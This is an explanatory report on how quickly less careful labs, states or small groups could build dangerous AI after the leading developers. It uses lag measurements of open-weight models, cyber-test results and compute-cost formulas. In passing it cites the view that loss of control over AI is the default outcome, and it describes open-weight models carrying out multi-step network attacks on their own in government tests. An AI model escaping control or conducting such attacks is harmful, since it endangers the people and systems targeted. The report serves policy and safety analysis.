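# Timelines for Dangerous AI Development by Actors Behind the Frontier

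## What is being estimated, and why does it matter?

Timelines for actors behind the frontier are estimates of how long a less careful company, state or private group would need to build a dangerous AI system once the leading developers could build one, or once those developers had agreed not to. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. Everyone else is a follower, such as a rival company, a government programme, a laboratory that publishes its models for anyone to download, or a small group with rented chips. Most plans for a careful path to very powerful AI include a leading developer slowing down at some point, and the value of slowing down depends on who would catch up and how soon.

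*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off its next model by six weeks, a delay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial". Suppose a leader waits for a period P before building something dangerous, and the nearest developer who will not wait is a period L behind. The world's first dangerous system then arrives later by whichever of P and L is shorter. If an equally capable rival carries on, waiting six weeks does not delay that system, though it may still make the careful company's model safer. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the leader could wait a year and still arrive first. Amodei's essay on the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and Amodei has asked Congress for rules that would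 bind the others too.

The size of the United States' lead in AI matters to people who want opposite policies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours a worldwide halt to frontier development. It argues that with a large lead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the lead to negotiate a wider agreement, but with a small lead or none, any pause has to include China from the start. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, instead wants the United States to stay ahead, and writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a tight race would force both sides to drop their caution.

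### Whose timeline, to what, and from when

No single answer exists, because the question has three blanks in it.

The timeline depends partly on the actor. A rival laboratory already has chips and experienced staff, and may lack only the leader's latest methods. A major state can draw on money, spies, legal power over its own companies and places to hide a data centre. A small state may have the money but must import nearly everything else. A criminal or private group probably cannot train a large model at all, and depends on what others release or fail to guard. The atomic bomb shows how widely timelines can vary between actors. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the American one, and would have needed only another year or two without its spies in the Manhattan Project. Yet about seventy years later, only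 nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was believed to have ever had one.

The estimate also depends on what counts as dangerous. At the low end, it means a model that greatly helps its user carry out cyber or biological attacks. Such a model matters most to people who lack the skill themselves. The MIRI agenda gives the example of doctoral-level help with biological weapons, which might transform what a terrorist group can do while changing little for a state. The user doesn't need to train a model from scratch and can instead use a copy of somebody else's, perhaps after a little further training to bring out the harmful ability, so this can take little computing power.

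A higher threshold is the ability to automate AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the spread of models with this ability as dangerous even if they are not weapons, because every group that holds one becomes a possible frontier developer, and a joint pause then needs more groups to agree. One threshold the agenda suggests for deciding when a model should not spread is a fivefold boost to AI research and development. Some researchers expect that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most of the research. If they are right, a follower who reaches automated research is already close to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If progress is slower, the two could be years apart, and estimating when a follower will reach one would not help much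 in estimating when it will reach the other.

With superintelligence, the follower's intentions matter less. MIRI's researchers think loss of control is the default outcome with present methods, so a well-meaning but hasty company worries them about as much as a hostile one. Readers who think control is easier will care more about who holds the system and what they want from it.

Forecasters must also choose how much harm has to follow before a system counts as dangerous. The MIRI agenda leaves open whether controls should aim to prevent extinction, billions of deaths or millions. Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. A lower threshold makes the estimated date earlier and includes weaker actors.

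An estimate also depends on its starting point, which can be when the frontier reaches an ability, when a pause takes effect, or when some actor decides to cheat. What the actor already has then matters as much as the date. The MIRI agenda separates the time an actor would need to manufacture its own AI chips, to build a data centre, and to reach a given level of model ability. A state that has to start by building a chip factory has all three steps ahead of it, while a company with a working data centre and a recent model of its own has only the last.

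### Lag and breakout time

Lag and breakout time are easy to confuse. Lag, which is also the leader's lead, is the time between the frontier reaching an ability and a follower reaching it. Breakout time is the time from a decision to break or ignore a limit until a dangerous system exists.

In nuclear arms control, breakout commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) puts Iran's breakout time at a year or more under the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and cites an American military estimate of "probably less than one week" by May 2025.

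That figure was easy to misread, and an AI version would be too. The one-year estimate covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although the Congressional Research Service points out that the US government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. It also left out the work of turning the material into a weapon. An AI estimate would have similar gaps if it counted only registered data centres, or if it covered training but not the work of putting the model to use. A short breakout time also does not show that anybody intends to break out. Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year after May 2019, and the Arms Control Association noted that the State Department still saw no decision to build a bomb.

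For AI, breakout time can be longer or shorter than lag. A follower today reads the leaders' papers, hires their former staff, and can train its own model on the outputs of theirs (distillation). If the leaders stopped, much of that help would stop too, and a follower six months behind might need much longer than six months to reach their level alone. But an actor that waits several years before breaking a limit can use the chip designs and open research produced in the meantime, and might then do in weeks what once took the leaders years. Researchers can already measure lag, with some difficulty, by comparing published models. Nobody has observed an AI breakout, so every estimate of breakout time relies on modelling or judgement.

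### What an AI project consumes

An AI model's abilities depend mainly on four inputs: chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of examples, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run in its summary of the field, for Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, and newer models may well have exceeded that.

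Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A developer running 100,000 of them at 40 per cent of that rate would need nearly five months to perform 5×10^26 operations.

Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for running models, rather than training them, that accounts for both.

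OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It also reports that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, the frontier model in early 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million.

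Algorithms determine how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, a ratio known as algorithmic efficiency. Data is what the model learns from. Skilled people find better methods and keep very large training runs from failing, and much of what they know is unpublished. The inputs can partly replace one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and extra chips can make up for inefficient methods.

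### Where the worry came from

The general problem predates today's language models. Bostrom begins by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, instead of the several kilograms of hard-to-make plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a real bomb needs. Secrecy would fail because students would rediscover the method, and a ban on the materials would come too late for many cities.

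Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing harm, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. A technology that is harder to build can still leave the world exposed if a single use does enough damage. A system that only a dozen organisations could build might therefore do so if one mistake were enough to devastate civilisation.

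In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Bergal considered scenarios in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, and thought them especially likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build. This is worse than a race with one reckless rival, because many people become able to build unsafe AGI while the careful leader is still working on safety.

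In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) predicted that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. He argued that because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, increasingly weak actors become able to build AGI with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. In his view, if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

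Yudkowsky's forecast was loose. He gives no calculation for the two years, and elsewhere in the same essay he puts the gap at six months, a year or three years. Both premises have also weakened since. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few months after the essay appeared, and OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 the following year. The expectation that several actors would be close together has held up better. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that could make models at or near the frontier. However, he was counting developers of ordinary frontier models, whereas Yudkowsky's two years start when a developer reaches an ability that none has yet shown.

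### Chips or ideas

The estimates rest on different assumptions about which input holds followers back. Suppose compute is the limiting input. If the leader's training run uses C operations, a follower's compute stays fixed at K, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of g each year, the follower must wait log(C/K) / log(g) years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits about 6.6 years if the requirement halves each year, and two years if it falls tenfold. If the follower's own compute also doubles every year, the 6.6 years shrink to 3.3.

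Those who think chips are the binding constraint expect C/K to stay large and g to be modest, at least for a developer without access to the leader's methods. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models in its scenarios for American and Chinese AI in 2028. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's future near the frontier depended on how many chips it could get. All three statements come from Anthropic, which gains commercially if its rivals stay short of chips, so they are better evidence of what proponents of this view believe than of whether they are right.

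If ideas are the constraint, a follower's position can change suddenly, because one leaked method or good discovery raises g, and export controls do nothing to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes chips as the most convenient thing for governments to control, because large numbers of them are detectable and few companies can make them, but it warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce how many chips a dangerous project needs. It also raises the question of how much the search for better algorithms depends on chips, since researchers test new methods by running experiments. If the search depends on them heavily, a chip shortage slows a follower's progress on algorithms as well as limiting the computing power it can use.

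The two views can be tested against what people can already observe. If chips are the limiting factor, followers with few of them should fall further behind as the leaders' training runs grow. If ideas are the limiting factor, followers should stay a fairly steady distance behind on far smaller budgets, and occasionally close most of the gap at once.

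## How far behind the frontier are followers today?

Nearly all the evidence on how far followers trail comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can test these models without the developer's cooperation, and their release dates are public. In 2026 the best of them were two to ten months behind the frontier, with much of that range due to the choice of test.

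### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a follower's lag by how much earlier a frontier model matched its score on some test. If a follower releases a model with score S on date D, and a frontier model first scored at least S on date T(S), the lag is D − T(S).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models, into one score. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded it on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind the frontier.

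A follower's distance from the best current model can grow while its lag at release stays the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the distance grew to nearly eight points. The lag at release was still five months, because it is counted from the date Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score.

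A lag shows how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure until a follower gets there. If the leaders speed up, a follower can keep the same lag while falling further behind in ability. This may have happened during 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April. The previous nine-point gain had taken more than eight months. If the scale stayed comparable over that time, a month of lag corresponded to about twice as much ability by the autumn as in the spring.

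The lag also grows by one day each day until a follower releases a better model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Most published figures give the lag on release day, when it is smallest.

A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi K2.6 would match GPT-5, which was released more than eight months earlier, and at the top it would have been ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI also recalculates the scale from time to time. OpenAI's o3 scored about six points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 data but less than three points below it in May 2026, although neither model had changed. A one-month difference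 between two published lags is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### The main measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January. For some models, the gap between release dates is longer. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, and its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5, and still scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

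Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a similar combined score called the Intelligence Index. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to compute a lag for each open-weight model that had beaten all earlier ones, 23 of the 324 in the data. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. It was shortest, at 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, released by the Beijing company Z.ai in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

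Intelligence Index scores are less reliable for old models, because the index uses today's hard tests and models from 2023 all score near the bottom. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history into eras and compares early models on the benchmarks that mattered when those models were released. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. On that scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The shortest lag Raschka lists is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

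Government testers have concentrated on hacking. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own cyber tests, mainly of two kinds. Narrow tasks each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The 7-month estimate comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the range result as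 weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model on mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similarly on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6.

The longest recent estimates come from a spring 2026 comparison of closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks. Researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. They measured the time from when a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed 4.3 months later, in January 2025. From about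 110 such crossings, the researchers estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

GLM-5.2 is a useful example of how much the measured lag depends on the test, because many people measured it within a few weeks. Each row below compares the model, released on 16 June 2026, with the frontier model it roughly matched.

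| Test | Comparable frontier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of standard coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined score across all subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
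| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Press coverage tended towards the top of the table. A week after GLM-5.2 was released, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found it clearly weaker than both on hacking.

### Why the measurements disagree

A model's score on a public test can rise more than its ability does. The questions may get into the training data by accident, or the developer may keep adjusting the model to raise its score on a well-known benchmark. All developers have some reason to tune their models this way, but a follower trying to show that it has caught up probably has more.

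CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed its model above the newer Opus 4.7 on coding.

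The 17-benchmark comparison suggests that the measured lag is about four months shorter on public benchmarks than on private ones. Training for the public tests probably doesn't explain all of that difference. The private benchmarks also contain more of the reasoning puzzles on which open-weight models do worst. In addition, OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. That access may have helped closed models and lengthened the measured lag.

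Easy tests completely hide how far followers lag. On one set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 95 per cent. When both models get nearly everything right, the difference between their scores is noise, and an index that includes many such tests will make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

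Followers also lag further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. The lag AISI measured on simulated networks was almost three months longer than the lag on its narrow tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from September 2026, in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a new test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Few developers can have prepared for that test. Most of the work that would make an AI system dangerous, such as running a long attack or doing original research, is more like these tests than like exam questions.

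Raschka's dates, like most others, begin when a frontier model goes on sale, but Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so counting from the release makes a follower's lag almost four months shorter. Followers hold models back too, though the known delays are shorter. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot began selling access to that model on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. The October date is more useful to a company that wants to know how close its rival is, while the publication of the weights in November is the relevant date for anyone worried about criminals removing the model's safeguards.

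A few biases instead make followers look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. Benchmarks tend to include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models it tested. That is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but it makes the measured lag longer than it would be against the versions customers can buy.

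The biases that shorten the measured lag look larger than the ones that lengthen it. A lag of two to four months on a public index probably means about five to eight months on work that neither side has prepared for, and longer if the leaders have better models in private. The most recent results are consistent with this. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges, where Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that was five months old by then.

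### China, the United States and the nearest rival

Figures for open-weight models are also mostly figures for China, because Chinese companies have built most of the leading open-weight models since early 2025. CAISI's overall comparison put the best Chinese model six months behind the American frontier in June 2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, leaving out every open-weight model that was not Chinese barely changed the results for any date after July 2024. Before then, Chinese models were further behind.

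Public scores show no sign that China's closed models are closer to the frontier than the ones its companies release for download. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only as a hosted service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index at the end of March 2026. Three weeks later, the downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. These scores don't rule out a stronger Chinese model that nobody outside its developer has seen.

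American open-weight models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. The best American one on 3 December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka placed it 177 days behind the frontier, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A handful of companies hold the American lead, and other American developers trail them by at least as much as Chinese developers do.

Those few companies are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, at 166. Raschka dates Fable 5.1's release to the start of September, so Google matched it in under two months. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. If one of these companies paused alone, the first concern would be the other two, and China would matter only if the pause lasted several months longer.

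### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because it was an unusually large jump in hacking ability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first. How long an open-weight model took to catch up depends on what counts as a match.

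In July, Kimi K3 was behind the most capable models at cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged between 28 and 29 steps.

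Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten in May. Kimi K3 therefore caught up within months if a single success is enough to count as having the ability, but not if the ability must be reliable. The right standard depends on the attacker, because a criminal who can try a thousand targets might not mind failing nine times in ten.

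By September the gap had narrowed a good deal. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that Z.ai's next model could, like Mythos Preview, build complete working attacks without human help. This was about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They claimed that both models have this ability, which is weaker than claiming that they are equally good at it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting Z.ai's model as dangerous.

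eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench in July. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, so the comparison is rough, but it puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview and well short of Mythos 5.

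Epoch AI's index of hacking ability points to a similar date. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This range is too close to the announcement to tell whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview or only that of the models just before it.

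Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a follower matching a frontier model. In December AISI found that it performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, and called it the first open-weight model at that level. Neither model completed the hardest range. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at such attacks as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by November 2026, at most about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. Followers had therefore made the same jump in capability as the leaders, after about the usual delay. AISI had warned in July that its figures could not predict whether this would happen.

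### What the lag says about an actor without help

There is little evidence that followers have fallen further behind as the leaders' training runs grew, as they should have if chips were the limiting input. Since 2024 the measured lag has varied between about two and ten months, with no lasting trend that all the methods agree on, while followers have used far less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 6×10^24 FLOP, less than an eightieth of its estimate for Grok 4, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher and came out less than seven months later. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but the errors in the two estimates would have to be enormous to close an eightyfold gap.

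All these followers had the help that comes with open competition, and they kept getting new chips, though fewer than the Americans. The steady lag therefore shows that followers with this much help can keep up on small budgets, but not how they would do without it. This makes the lag weaker evidence than it appears for the view that ideas matter more than chips.

Suppose the leaders stopped, and a follower four months behind lost access to new chips and outside research. The leaders covered the remaining distance in four months with their own chips and staff. The follower would need 16 months if it worked at a quarter of their speed, and more than three years at a tenth. The measured lags can't be used to estimate its speed, because no follower in the data has had to work alone. They are even less useful for predicting when a follower would reach abilities that no leader has reached, since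 it would not know which methods work.

They are more informative about where such an actor would start. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an actor cut off in December 2026 could still begin with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches the frontier of summer 2026. If a published model already has the feared ability, cutting the actor off from research comes too late. A small group may not need a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of a given frontier model within a year of its release.

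Kimi K3's poor results in July offer one hint about how losing some outside help affects followers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of those answers. That would have given Kimi K3 Claude's general skill but not its ability to build attacks. If that explanation is right, the filters did not hold followers back for long, because GLM-5.3 was building complete attacks by September and Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 by November. But Z.ai and Moonshot had lost only one kind of help, and they still had their chips and other researchers' published work.

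## How quickly does the computing power needed for a given ability fall?

A follower that cannot afford the leader's training run today can wait until the same ability costs less. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less training compute, and chipmakers keep increasing the compute a dollar buys. The wait might be anywhere from about one year to ten, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve.

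### The waiting time

The simple formula for a follower's wait, in which an ability takes C operations today and the follower can afford only K, can also take account of cheaper chips. If better algorithms divide the requirement by a factor a each year, and better chips multiply what the same budget buys by a factor h, the wait in years is

t = ln(C/K) / (ln a + ln h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes today's rates to be 3 for algorithms and 1.37 for chips. A follower with a hundredth of the required compute then waits 4.61 / (1.10 + 0.31) years, or about 3.3. For a world in which an international agreement restricts both AI research and chips, Parshall borrows lower rates from another researcher, Robi Rahman: 1.5 for algorithms and 1.06 for chips. The same follower then waits about 9.9 years. Rahman's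 rates are assumptions about a regime that nobody has tried, so the 9.9 years is an illustration and not a forecast.

The wait depends much more on how fast chips and algorithms improve than on the exact shortfall in compute. If the follower has a two-hundredth of the required compute instead of a hundredth, it waits six months longer at today's rates, or 18 months longer at the restricted ones. The 3.3-year wait would grow to 4.2 years if chips stopped improving, or to 14.6 years if algorithms stopped improving instead.

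A follower can also shorten the wait by spending more. If its budget grew 3.5-fold a year, Parshall's figure for current spending growth, it would wait only 1.7 years. A large company or a state might sustain that growth for a while, but a small group could not.

### Cheaper training also helps the leader

The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and describes two consequences of such falls. More actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. There is also a performance effect, in which everyone, including the leader, gets better performance from a given budget. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance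 Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

In their model, a new ability first appears at the developer with the largest budget, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals. By then the largest developer has built something better, so a dangerous ability spreads even if the leader stays ahead.

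Leaders also keep raising their training compute, still about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If everyone uses the same algorithms, and these improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is then where the leader was 1.7 years ago. On a fixed budget, however, the follower's compute grows only 37 per cent a year, through better chips, so it needs 3.3 years to reach the leader's present level and its lag grows by almost half a year every year.

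A growing lead doesn't protect anyone if the follower's weaker model is already good enough to do the damage. Pilz and colleagues point out that for some tasks, better performance hardly matters beyond a certain level. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders little advantage. They note that something similar could happen with weapons, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

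### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate: the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a range of two- to sixfold a year.

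Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar ability and found a median fall of about tenfold a year, though results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results, and forecast 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined.

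Other estimates of progress are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines an estimate of how fast running costs fall with three estimates for training, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than tenfold in total, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

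The table shows what each estimate would mean for a follower with a hundredth of the required compute, if chips improve 1.37-fold a year.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor (range) | Wait in years (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning method since 2018 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs and training combined | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 3.7 (2.0–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 3.3 (1.0–6.4) |
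| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10 (2–400) | 1.8 (0.7–4.6) |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 (2–50) | 1.8 (1.1–4.6) |
| MIRI | Forecast for followers catching up | 20 (2–200) | 1.4 (0.8–4.6) |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend line is often fitted to only a handful of models. Ho and colleagues' statistical method also treats all developers as having equally good software at any one time. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

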